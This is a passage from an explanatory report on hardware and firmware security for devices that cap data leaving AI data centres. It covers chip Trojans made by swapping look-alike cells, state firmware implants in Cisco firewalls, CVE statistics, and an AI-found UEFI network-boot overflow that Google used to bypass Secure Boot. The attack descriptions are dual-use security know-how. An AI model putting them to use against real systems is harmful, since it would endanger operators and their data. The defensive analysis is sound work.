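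Dorschel and colleagues therefore scored the similarity of each pair of cells as the share of their vias that line up, so a pair with 12 matching vias out of 16 scores 0.75. The average was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.5 at 28 nm. Five pairs at 28 nm scored a perfect 1 even though the two cells had different functions. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each.

In nearly all of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs to design a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges approve every program, so any program could read protected memory. The swaps required no new wiring, and the images would not have revealed them.

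The designs were checked in simulation but not manufactured. The backdoor would also become obvious as soon as an ordinary program tried something forbidden and succeeded. Hiding it behind a trigger would require many more cell changes, which would make it easier for inspectors to spot under a microscope.

Sharper images would help only partly, because some of the cells have the same pattern. Researchers have also shown that altering the doping, the impurities that control how transistors conduct, can change a circuit without obviously changing its image. Special microscope methods can reveal such changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect these methods to be costly to use on a whole chip.

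Designers can defend against cell swaps by avoiding the nine confusable cell types, so that any replacement looks different from the cell that should be there. In the 28 nm processor, this increased the area by only 0.013% and the power use by 0.022%. Protecting the layout in other ways seems harder. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect their 7 nm layouts from three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

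This image comparison depends on a trustworthy original layout. Both studies assume that the design file is free of Trojans and that any tampering happens after it leaves the designers. If a Trojan came from a purchased design block or a corrupted design tool, it would be in both the file and the chip, so the two would match. The buyer of an ordinary FPGA usually has no layout to compare with, so only the manufacturer can make this check.

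### What states are documented to have done

Researchers have inserted Trojans into finished chip layouts and had the chips manufactured, so the attack is possible. But there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state changing a chip's circuits this way. Documented state operations mostly involve intercepting shipments and altering firmware.

*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINTs Hardest Targets*, a leaked newsletter from the US National Security Agency, describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, installing "beacon implants" and sending it on. It ranks these operations among the most productive carried out by the agency's hacking unit. In one case, a beacon connected back to the agency after several months, and the agency used it to break further into the device and survey the network.

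Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* noted that the allegations included no details of specific Cisco products or implant methods. However, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) says that photographs showed NSA employees opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began shipping some equipment to fake addresses.

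Attacks on Cisco firewalls show what firmware implants can do. In May 2025, several government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate break-ins at government organisations. Cisco (2025) found that the attackers had combined previously unknown flaws to take control of its ASA 5500-X firewalls remotely. On some devices they also altered ROMMON, the firmware that starts the firewall, to keep their access through restarts and software upgrades. They switched off logging, intercepted administrators' commands and deliberately crashed devices to prevent diagnosis.

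On 25 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued emergency directive *ED 25-03*, which gave federal agencies until the end of the next day to collect memory dumps from their internet-facing ASA firewalls and ordered them to disconnect the oldest models permanently. CISA said the attackers had been able to alter the firewalls' firmware since at least 2024.

Cisco linked the break-ins with high confidence to the group behind an earlier campaign called ArcaneDoor. Cisco had called that campaign state-sponsored without naming a country, while Wired's sources said it appeared to match China's interests, as The Record reported. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that a state was behind the break-ins, but weaker evidence about which one.

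Cisco saw altered startup firmware only on models made before it introduced Secure Boot and the Trust Anchor module. The module seems to have helped here, although the Thrangrycat attack had defeated it in a router. CISA said that Secure Boot on Cisco's newer Firepower models would detect the change.

But the newer models were infected in a different way. In April 2026, Cisco disclosed an implant in their base operating system. The attackers had got in before customers installed the September 2025 security upgrades, and the implant survived those upgrades. Pulling out the power cord removed it, but an ordinary restart did not. At least one US federal agency was infected, according to SecurityWeek. So the attackers got onto the devices even though the hardware check may have kept them out of the startup firmware.

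None of these attackers needed to change a chip's design. A silicon Trojan takes years of preparation and may end up in the wrong products, while an intercepted parcel or an unpatched firewall gives access to a chosen victim within months. Attackers could turn to silicon if egress limiters closed off the easier routes. The public record is also biased toward firmware attacks, because investigators can copy and read altered firmware but rarely have the time, equipment or design files to examine silicon.

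### Control features that governments want

Some backdoor disputes concern features that a government would require openly. In 2025, US lawmakers proposed making exporters equip advanced AI chips with location verification, and some commentators wanted a remote off switch. In August of that year, NVIDIA argued that a built-in kill switch or backdoor is itself a vulnerability, because hackers and hostile states would try to take control of it. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. NVIDIA accepted features such as remote wiping if they are optional and the user controls them.

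People who propose location checks reply that these are very different from a kill switch, because they don't let anyone stop the chip or read its memory. A trusted server can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip can use the same kind of key it uses for attestation, and the engineers can publish the whole method.

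The ProASIC3 case supports NVIDIA's argument against a remote off switch. The chip's maker considered a privileged function safe behind a secret key, but one extracted key worked in four product families. A key to an off switch in AI chips would be an obvious target, and a thief or a hostile government could use it to shut down data centres. The argument is weaker against location checks. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could fake its location, but that alone would not give them the weights stored on it. The risk would grow if location checks needed new privileged firmware or a permanent outside connection, which a weight enclave is supposed to avoid.

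### Is an off-the-shelf FPGA harder to target?

An egress limiter built on an FPGA has some protection from a factory backdoor, because the FPGA's maker sells the same model for cars, medical devices and radios and usually does not know what a customer will build with it. In a custom chip, somebody at the factory could find the limiter's byte counter in the layout and change a few cells. In an FPGA, the counter doesn't exist until the developer loads a bitstream, and the developer can have the design tool place it differently in each unit. A factory-made Trojan aimed at that counter would therefore be very hard to build.

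A general backdoor, such as a hidden command in the loader or the debugging port that reads or replaces the bitstream, would work whatever the customer had built. Skorobogatov and Woods did not need to know what a ProASIC3 was for, and the chip families that shared its key went into military, medical and industrial products. As with Starbleed, a remote intruder would still need a route to the port. But one engineer who commented on Schneier's 2012 post always connected the port to a networked microcontroller so that customers could update the product without opening it.

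The anonymity is also easy to lose. A supplier can guess a lot from an order with an AI company's name on it, and job advertisements or published designs may reveal which chip a limiter uses. The developer can make targeting harder by buying ordinary stock through a distributor and choosing units at random. This works best against interception, because the NSA's method depended on knowing which parcel was going to which customer. But the developer has to use a distributor authorised by the manufacturer, or it may swap the risk of a tampered chip for the risk of a counterfeit one.

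## How often do chips and firmware ship with flaws?

Putting a backdoor in a chip takes a capable attacker, but chips and firmware also ship with unintended flaws. There seem to be no published failure rates for egress limiters or data diodes. The best substitutes are figures for chips and firmware in general, which differ greatly in what they count.

### Bugs that get past the designers

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 people, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGA projects. Of the FPGA participants who answered the question, 98% said at least one non-trivial bug had reached production. The share was 87% in Siemens EDA's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024).

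For custom chips, the survey measures first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version is good enough to go into production. Only 5% of participants reported this in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. The rest had to correct the design and manufacture it again, which engineers call a respin. Respins happen before production, so these figures don't mean that 95% of chips on sale are faulty, but they do show how often design mistakes get past testing on a computer.

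The FPGA figure is more relevant to a limiter because it counts bugs in finished products. Siemens EDA's *Part 2* (2022) explains that FPGA projects have no equivalent of the respin count, since engineers can load a corrected bitstream.

The 2024 results also allow a rough estimate of how many bugs a typical project had. According to Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, 13% of FPGA projects had only trivial bugs in production, and 60% had two or more non-trivial ones. If non-trivial bugs occur independently, at an average of $\lambda$ per project, the share of projects with none is

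$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda}.$$

If 13% of projects have no flaws, the model gives an average of $\lambda \approx 2$ flaws per project. It then predicts that 60% of projects have two or more, which matches the survey. For 2026, when about 2% of participants reported none, it gives an average of roughly four.

These figures probably overstate the risk for a simple limiter. Siemens EDA sells tools for finding such bugs, and many of its 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators. About 98% of the FPGA projects contained at least one embedded processor, which a byte counter doesn't need. A "non-trivial" bug also isn't necessarily exploitable. But the FPGA teams spent an average of 51% of project time checking their designs, so the bugs were not simply due to a lack of testing.

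The long-term trend is less certain because the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024. First-silicon success was 32% in 2020 and 24% in the next survey, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* and Siemens EDA. In the Siemens EDA blog post *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster warns against blaming the decline on any single cause. Logic errors are still a major reason for respins, but participants also reported problems with firmware, security, power and timing.

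### Known bugs in processors

Processor makers publish errata, which are lists of bugs they have found in chips already on sale. The database *RemembERR* collects 2,563 errata entries for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. Without duplicates, these entries cover 743 different bugs for Intel and 385 for AMD. Some persisted through 11 generations of chips.

The manufacturers suggested no workaround for 35.9% of the Intel bugs and 28.1% of the AMD bugs, about 375 in total. Many errata are harmless to most users, and a missing workaround doesn't mean that an attacker can exploit the bug. But without a workaround, anyone building a security product on the chip has little guidance on how to handle the bug.

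About 49% of the bugs appear only when two or more different kinds of trigger occur together, such as a change of settings and a change of power state. A test that varies one condition at a time would miss these bugs, as it would a hardware Trojan with a rare trigger. Power management was a frequent source of bugs, which is a reason to leave it out of a limiter.

Errata list only the bugs that testing missed and someone later found. *12 Fuzzing*, a set of MIT lecture slides, puts the number of bugs introduced during the design of Intel's Pentium 4 at about 8,000. *RemembERR* lists 743 Intel bugs across 12 Core generations, an average of about 62 per generation. If those later designs started with at least as many bugs as the Pentium 4, the known remaining bugs are less than 1% of the original number. Testing therefore seems to work well, but it doesn't catch every error in a complex processor.

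### Hardware, firmware and software at the same company

Intel also reports security flaws separately from errata. SecurityWeek's *Intel Patched 374 Vulnerabilities in 2024* (2025) lists 272 flaws in software, 81 in firmware and 21 in hardware. Hardware accounted for less than 6% of the total, but this share is not a failure rate, because Intel sells many drivers and utilities and the figures don't adjust for the amount of code in each category.

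Intel found all 21 hardware flaws itself. In Intel's *Proactive Security Assurance*, Anders Fogh explains that engineers found many of them by checking existing chips for problems they had discovered in new products. The hardware count rose partly because Intel was looking harder for flaws that older chips already had.

Attestation depends heavily on firmware. Intel (2026) compared its own record with AMD's for the firmware in their roots of trust and in their trusted execution environments, which the industry calls confidential computing products.

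| Firmware flaws reported, 2023–2025 | Found by the maker | Found by outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD root of trust | 72 | 13 | 85 |
| Intel root of trust | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| AMD confidential computing | 36 | 19 | 55 |
| Intel confidential computing | 26 | 5 | 31 |

Intel uses these figures to advertise its products, and the comparison is not entirely fair to AMD. AMD's security processor does more jobs than Intel's equivalent, and 2023 was the first full year in which AMD reported flaws it had found itself, which makes its record look worse than if it had kept them private. AMD also had more flaws found by outsiders, which the new reporting doesn't affect, although researchers may have spent more time on AMD's chips. Both companies had dozens of flaws in this kind of firmware within three years, which matters more to a developer relying on attestation than the gap between them.

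AMD (2026) has since disclosed flaws in its server processors that its own staff and outside auditors found. One flaw, which AMD rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity, could let an attacker with high privileges switch on an on-chip debugging interface.

### Counting hardware CVEs

Public records seem to show that hardware flaws have increased rapidly from almost none. Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* counts entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) with a hardware weakness label: 1 in 2010, 2 in 2015, 115 in 2020, 265 in 2022 and 566 in 2025. Arteris sells tools for checking the security of chip designs, so it benefits if customers find these numbers alarming.

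The labels come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of mistake that the non-profit MITRE runs. MITRE's *News & Events* (2020) records that hardware weaknesses entered the catalogue only in February 2020, so the figures for 2010 and 2015 are almost meaningless. For example, when researchers extracted the ProASIC3's secret key in 2012, the catalogue had no hardware section. Firmware Security's *SCAP CWE new hardware view organizes weaknesses around concepts* (2020) predicted that nobody would relabel most of the older flaws, and noted that the new labels did not cover firmware.

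The nearly fivefold increase since 2020 is more informative, but some of it presumably reflects people learning to use the new labels. MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025) provides a partial check that doesn't rely on labels. A working group used a language model to analyze the descriptions of CVEs numbered from 2021 to 2024, then reviewed the results by hand. The group found 1,026 CVEs with hardware-related causes, or about 257 a year, which is close to Arteris' figure for 2022. This supports the scale of the industry count, but a single four-year total can't confirm the trend.

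The total also depends on how strictly a hardware flaw is defined. After adding company advisories and research papers, the working group had 4,112 entries. It discarded 3,034 as software, firmware or protocol flaws and removed 234 duplicates. Another 350 were flaws in hardware devices that were not clearly caused by the hardware itself. Only 478 entries contained enough detail to match a hardware flaw to a specific weakness. MITRE also complains that hardware makers submit little CVE data.

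Even when a flaw has a label, the label may be wrong or vague. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du et al., 2026) compared the labels of 15,556 flaws in open-source software with the code and its fixes. Only 49.7% of the labels matched this evidence exactly. Most of the others were debatable, but 3.6% contradicted the evidence. Accuracy varied most with the organisation that assigned the label. The study didn't cover chips, whose labels would be even harder to check because outsiders usually can't see the design.

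Low counts are also poor evidence that chips are safer than software. Arteris counted one hardware entry in the NVD for 2010 and two for 2015, while Intel and AMD acknowledged more than a thousand processor bugs over a period that included both years. Most of those bugs were probably not security flaws, but few outsiders could have checked, because commercial chips are almost entirely proprietary. NIST (2024) notes that people often assume hardware is secure, and describes numerous ways it can fail.

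### Flaws that attackers have used

On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. MegaRAC runs on baseboard management controllers, small computers on server motherboards that let staff monitor, restart or reinstall a server remotely, even when its main processor is off. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, the flaw let remote attackers get past the login and was the first in this type of controller to enter the catalogue. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and disclosed it in March 2025.

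A controller like this can let an intruder remotely carry out attacks that would otherwise require access to the machine, such as extracting signing keys from AMD's Milan processors.

GCVE, another vulnerability database, lists the MegaRAC flaw as CWE-290, a general label for bypassing a login by spoofing. A count based on hardware labels would therefore miss it, even though most buyers would consider the affected component part of the hardware.

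CISA added two other flaws on the same day, one in a D-Link router and one in the operating system of Fortinet's firewalls. The Fortinet flaw's CVE number dates from 2019, so attackers can still exploit a device flaw years after it becomes known.

The catalogue shows that attackers do exploit firmware, as they did in the Cisco firewall break-ins, but it can't show how often. A flaw appears there only if it has a CVE number and someone has evidence of an attack. Investigators rarely examine management controllers, and a limiter with a few dozen customers might never appear in the catalogue, however flawed it is.

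### How much does a small design help?

Supporters of limiters can reply that most of these figures describe much larger products. The expected number of defects is roughly the number of lines of code multiplied by the defect density. The table below illustrates this by applying three assumed densities to the 200-line byte counter discussed earlier, a full limiter design of 3,000 lines, the same limiter with 100,000 lines of vendor firmware, and a server running 10 million lines.

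| Code | Defects at 0.1 per 1,000 lines | At 1 per 1,000 | At 10 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte counter, 200 lines | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Limiter, 3,000 lines | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| Limiter with vendor firmware, 103,000 lines | 10 | 103 | 1,030 |
| Server, 10 million lines | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

At any given defect density, the server has more than 3,000 times as many defects as the limiter alone. Including the vendor firmware in the limiter's total reduces that ratio to about 100, so the firmware can contribute more defects than the developer's own code.

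However, defect density is only a rough guide to exploitable flaws. It varies with the language, the skill of the engineers and the amount of testing, and a line of RTL is not equivalent to a line of server software. Defects also tend to cluster in complicated code. Intruders can exploit only the defects they can reach, and the risk of a deliberate backdoor doesn't depend on defect density.

Risk also does not fall in proportion to the number of defects, because an intruder may need only one. Suppose that code has 1 defect per 1,000 lines and that 1% of defects are exploitable. The server would then have about 100 exploitable flaws. The limiter with vendor firmware would have a 64% chance of having at least one, and the limiter alone about a 3% chance. Cutting defects a hundredfold would therefore help much less than cutting them to nearly zero.

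But 1% is probably too low for the limiter's own code. Much of a server's software is unrelated to protecting the weights, while a large part of a byte counter directly enforces the cap, and a single mistake, such as using a 32-bit counter, can defeat it. If a third of the defects in the 3,000 lines were exploitable, the limiter alone would have a 63% chance of containing at least one exploitable defect.

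## What flaws has AI found in firmware?

The best-documented flaw that AI has found in firmware is CVE-2026-97631, a mistake in EDK II. Most hardware makers use this open-source code to build their UEFI firmware, the software that runs first when a computer switches on. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that most of the world's server vendors and data centres use the affected firmware. The mistake entered the code in April 2008, and AI systems at Google and Anthropic found it independently in 2026.

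### A mistake in copying network messages

The flaw is in the driver for network boot, which lets a computer load its operating system from another machine instead of its own disk. According to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026), data centres constantly use network boot to install, reinstall and recover servers, and many servers try it first every time they power on.

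During a network boot, the driver copies incoming error messages into a fixed-size space in memory. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, describes two errors in the copying loop. When a message was too long, the loop copied the amount that did not fit instead of the amount that did. If the space held 100 bytes and the message had 250, the loop would copy 150. It also lost track of where the next piece of a message belonged. Either error could make the driver write past the end of the space and over other parts of the firmware's memory. This is called a buffer overflow, one of the oldest kinds of flaw in C programs.

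An attacker needs no password, but has to reach the machine while it is booting, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the attack is certain to crash the machine, but that the attacker must also know its firmware build to run code on it. Faisal adds that the attacker must be on the local network. This excludes most attackers on the internet, but a weight thief who has already taken over one server in a data centre may well be on the same network as the others.

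### How Google got past Secure Boot

Google's firmware security team built a working attack in its lab. A small piece of code repaired the damaged memory to prevent a crash, then altered the firmware's signature checks. Dan Holmes-Mitra, a Google engineer, wrote that "with Secure Boot still enabled, the firmware booted an unsigned OS image without complaint" (quoted in The Hacker News).

Secure Boot failed because it is part of the firmware the attacker had taken over. Google's code changed Secure Boot's check, whereas the old signed boot loaders that ESET identified passed the check while it was working normally.

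Attestation on an ordinary server could fail for the same reason. The firmware in storage is unchanged, so its fingerprint still matches, and that firmware also measures the operating system. An attacker who controls it could record the fingerprint of a genuine system while starting a different one. AMD's protected virtual machines are safer because the separate security processor measures them. But virtual machines often start with their own firmware built from EDK II, so they may need the repair too.

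An egress limiter outside the servers would still have capped outgoing data despite a firmware flaw shared by most of the world's servers, unless the limiter itself ran on an ordinary computer with the same firmware. This supports the case for using a separate device.

### What the models did and what people did

Google found the flaw in May with a review pipeline built on its Gemini models. The pipeline cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer sees the result. Without the reachability test, engineers could spend months on the many mistakes in a large program that no outside input can trigger. The team then developed the attack against Secure Boot.

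Anthropic found the flaw in early September using an unreleased research model, which worked from the source code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. Faisal writes that the model identified the copying loop and analyzed what would happen if an error message were abnormally large, a case that human reviewers tend to overlook. The model also wrote a fix, tests for it, versions of it for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers reproduced the flaw in a laboratory and verified the model's work before sending the fix to TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II. TianoCore then refined the fix.

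The people involved were specialists. TianoCore's advisory credits Holmes-Mitra and Anthropic's Alex Matrosov, apparently the same Matrosov who presented firmware research for the security company Binarly earlier in the year. Someone also had to decide that old network-boot code was worth searching. The case shows that AI can find a flaw that experts had missed, but not that someone without expertise could have managed the whole project.

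Another Anthropic project suggests that AI can do much of the search with little human help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes giving a model a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model first ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies then examine the most promising files, run the program to test for suspected flaws, and write reports. A final copy discards reports of trivial problems. Engineers with no security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a working attack the next morning.

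People did most of their work after the search. Security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of them. This checking was slow, and by April 2026 maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the project had found.

### Why nobody noticed for 18 years

According to Faisal's summary of Anthropic's account, maintainers revised the faulty code four times, auditors reviewed it and fuzzing projects tested it. In November 2010, somebody added the same calculation to the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system.

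People had already found other flaws in the same package. In January 2024, the French security company Quarkslab disclosed nine vulnerabilities in its IPv6 code. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying they had made only a "cursory inspection". Finding nine flaws that way should have prompted a thorough review. But the package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and TianoCore did not rank it as its highest-priority unmaintained package until February 2026.

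So the 18 years were due to neglect as well as difficulty. Millions of machines ran this code, but nobody was responsible for maintaining it. A model can examine such code even if no one has taken an interest in it, which is probably a bigger advantage in firmware than in a popular web browser, whose makers already employ large security teams.

### From a corrected file to a repaired server

| Date | Event |
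|---|---|
| April 2008 | The faulty calculation enters EDK II |
| May 2026 | Google finds it |
| Early September 2026 | Anthropic finds it |
| 15 October | TianoCore merges the fix |
| 22 October | TianoCore publishes its advisory, with a severity of 9.5 out of 10 |
| 26 October | Microsoft fixes Project Mu, its own version of EDK II |
| 11–13 November | Dates of HPE's fixed firmware for several server families |
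| Early December | Many servers still have no fix |

ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) describes the state of repairs on 2 December. Supermicro had fixed firmware available for some models, but offered it for many older boards only "by request". AMD referred customers to their hardware manufacturers. The stable releases of Debian, a version of Linux, still had the flaw in the firmware they supply for virtual machines. Updating that package would not repair the firmware of the physical server that runs the virtual machines.

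Fixes are slow because they pass through several companies. After TianoCore corrects the shared source code, firms such as AMI and Insyde have to build and test new versions of their commercial firmware, and server makers have to do the same for the versions they adapt to each model. The data centre then has to restart every server, often while customers are using it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines, and ThreatRoundup reports that Anthropic estimates 6 to 12 months or more for critical UEFI fixes.

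Vendors also tend to put many changes into one update. The hosts of an Eclypsium podcast described organisations having to install a broad upgrade to fix a few flaws, at the risk of altered settings and compatibility problems. An AI developer in the middle of a long training run therefore has a reason to delay updating its cluster.

Earlier repairs were slow too. The CERT Coordination Center told AMI about Quarkslab's nine flaws on 3 August 2023, and Sarvepalli dates AMI's statement on them to 9 January 2024, more than five months later. Fixes can take as long for virtual machines, even though their firmware is an ordinary software package. Red Hat's *Bug 2420637 (CVE-2025-2296)* (2025) recorded a different EDK II flaw on 9 December 2025, and *RHSA-2026:18465* (2026) announced the fix for the newest version of Red Hat's Linux system 161 days later, on 19 May 2026.

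Owners can reduce the risk before new firmware is available. According to ThreatRoundup, Red Hat says machines that start from their own disks are not exposed to CVE-2026-97631 through network boot, so staff can turn network boot off where they don't need it. Where they do need it, they can keep the network used for installing servers separate from everything else.

### Other firmware, including firmware without source code

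There seem to be few other public cases in which AI clearly found a serious flaw in firmware, though others are probably being kept secret while makers prepare fixes. Intel gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Carlini and colleagues tested, through Anthropic's programme for defenders. Intel's *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* says the company will use the model to scan drivers, system firmware and embedded firmware, and to explore some hardware. This is still only a plan, but it suggests that makers expect to find flaws.

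The baseboard management controllers on server motherboards would be a good place to look for flaws. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and others. Scans found 86,000 such controllers exposed to the internet. TechRadar does not credit AI with finding these flaws. Repairs are slow here as well. One flaw that let software on a server read and write its controller's memory became public in January 2019, but affected chips shipped for years afterwards.

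Flaws that AI finds in ordinary software can also affect these controllers, because many of the controllers run Linux. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on Linux that runs code remotely without user action. Whether the attack works on a given controller depends on its Linux version and which features are switched on. But a flaw in a shared component can affect devices that nobody thought to examine.

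Manufacturers supply most firmware only as a binary, a compiled file of machine instructions, without the source code. Researchers use a decompiler to turn the instructions back into approximate C, which is harder to understand than the source code because it lacks the comments and most of the original names. Matrosov and Pagani (2026) used decompiled code to show how large firmware has become.

| Program | Lines of decompiled C |
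|---|---|
| SQLite, a common database | 183,000 |
| Linux kernel | 6.5 million |
| UEFI firmware of a laptop | 7.1 million |
| Software of a management controller | 8.9 million |

AI models can find flaws in software without its source code. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could find ways to attack closed-source software, and Anthropic's later model found a way to crash Windows remotely. In a March 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 found security problems in the machine code of a 1986 utility for the Apple II. That program was tiny and ran on a simple processor, so the result is fairly good evidence of what AI could find in a small microcontroller's firmware but weak evidence for a modern server's.

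Confirming a suspected flaw is harder. A researcher can run a Windows program on any suitable computer, but firmware is written for particular chips and may not start without them. Some makers also encrypt their firmware, so researchers have to extract it from the device first. Withholding the source code therefore slows a search, but gives much less protection than it did when reading decompiled code took a specialist weeks.

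### What carries over to a limiter

A limiter's owner has far less code to search. The laptop firmware that Matrosov and Pagani measured is more than 2,000 times as long as the 3,000-line limiter in the earlier estimate. Even allowing for the difference between decompiled and source code, a model could examine every line of the limiter many times.

The cost is small for an AI developer. Carlini and colleagues ran their search about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. If a single run has a probability $p$ of finding a particular flaw, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

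$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, 1,000 runs would all miss the flaw about once in 23,000 tries, but if $p$ is 0.01%, they would all miss it 90% of the time. Runs of the same model are also not independent, because every copy may miss the same kind of mistake. Repeated searches are therefore good at removing flaws the model can recognise, but they provide little evidence about any others.

Some of the flaws that AI models have found closely resemble ones that would break a limiter. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, which stored a number in 16 bits in one place and 32 bits in another. A video with an unusually large number of sections could make the 16-bit number match a value reserved for "empty". In OpenBSD, it found a 27-year-old flaw that depended partly on a 32-bit number wrapping around. A limiter whose byte counter returns to zero after 4.3 GB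 would have a simpler version of the same flaw, and a current model would very likely find it.

But confirming a limiter's flaws requires a different test. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool detects them automatically, which lets the model check its own findings. A limiter that lets too much data out may never crash or access the wrong memory. The developer would have to test the rule itself by simulating the device and checking that the number of bytes leaving it never exceeds the allowance. This is manageable for a device with one rule.

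The test also has to cover the system around the code, such as a management port that can restart the device and clear the count. A model given only the program cannot determine what the port is connected to.

The vendor's parts are harder to search, because the developer usually has only a binary for the optical module's firmware and may be unable to read the chip's boot ROM. If the counter is on an FPGA, the developer also has to search chip logic, where mistakes look different from those in C.

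### Who gains when both sides can search

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run. They compare AI models with fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which now run constantly against important open-source programs. They think attackers could gain more in the short run, depending on how AI companies release their models.

Giving defenders early access to a model works well for a browser, because its maker can update most users within days. But if server firmware takes 6 to 12 months to repair, a head start of a few months ends before the fixes arrive. A speaker on Eclypsium's podcast argued that AI may speed up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. CVE-2026-97631 fits that description, because the fix was written quickly and most of the remaining delay is in testing and installing it.

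Someone else may also find the same flaw while the repair is under way. Google and Anthropic found this one about four months apart, and Anthropic concluded that others with similar tools could have found it too. Suppose that $g$ other groups are searching, and each has a probability $q$ of finding the flaw in any month. The chance that at least one finds it within $m$ months is

$$1 - (1-q)^{gm}.$$

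About six months passed between Google's discovery and HPE's fixed firmware. If ten other groups had been searching independently, each with a monthly chance $q$ of finding the same flaw, the chance that at least one would have found it in that time is 45% if $q$ is 1%, and 95% if $q$ is 5%. Nobody knows the real number of groups or the real $q$, but even a low monthly chance adds up when repairs take this long.

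TianoCore's maintainers now argue that keeping such flaws secret achieves little, because someone else's AI can easily rediscover them. Secrecy is also becoming harder to maintain. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, counted at least two other cases in one week of October in which news of a flaw got out too early.

But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, and TianoCore's advisory appeared about three weeks before HPE's new firmware. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known but unpatched flaws into working attacks. ThreatRoundup reports that three public repositories hold purported exploit code for CVE-2026-97631, although it warns that such code is often fake. By 2 December, nobody had reported a real attack. Early publication makes most sense when owners can protect themselves without the new firmware, as they could here by turning off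 network boot.

The owner of a limiter has a better chance than the owner of a server of finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. The limiter's owner has the source code, which an attacker would have to steal or reconstruct from a device, and can search it before installing anything. The owner also has few units, and can update or replace them within days of finding a flaw. The owner loses much of this advantage if the limiter contains a vendor's network software or management firmware, because an attacker can buy other products that contain the same code and search it, and the owner has to wait for the vendor to fix any flaw.

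## Can AI find flaws in chip designs?

The flaws AI can find in a chip depend partly on which description of the chip it has. A developer who builds an egress limiter on an FPGA can give an AI model the source code of the byte counter. But the counter runs on a chip that another company designed, and that company rarely shares the chip's source code.

### From source code to a finished chip

| Form of the design | What it contains | Who normally has it |
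|---|---|---|
| RTL source | Readable code, with names and comments | The designer, or anyone if the design is open |
| Netlist | A list of logic gates and the wires between them | The designer, and a factory that derives it from the layout |
| Bitstream | The settings that turn an FPGA into a particular circuit | The maker of the product, and anyone who extracts and decrypts the file |
| Finished chip | The circuit itself, which outsiders can run and measure | Anyone who buys one |

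RTL is the easiest form to search, but its flaws rarely look like the buffer overflows that AI finds in C programs. Suppose a limiter stores its cap in a register that should ignore new values once staff have locked it. If an engineer leaves the lock check out of one path that writes to the register, the device will still pass every ordinary test, but an intruder who finds that path can raise the cap. The flaw doesn't cause a crash, so a person or an AI model has to know what the lock is supposed to do in order to notice it.

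### Tests with planted bugs

Researchers have mostly tested AI on designs with deliberately planted bugs, so that they know what it should find. In *MARVEL* (Collini, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a supervisor AI agent reads a chip's documentation, decides what the chip has to protect, and sends six other agents to check the design with tools such as simulators. *SecureRAG-RTL* (Hasan, Airehenbuwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models a module (one block of a design) and the ten most relevant entries from a list of 50 known types of hardware weakness. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (Santana, Gyaase and Zheng, 2026) took Microsoft's Copilot through fixed steps, from describing a module to testing and repairing it.

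| Experiment | Models | Test set | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
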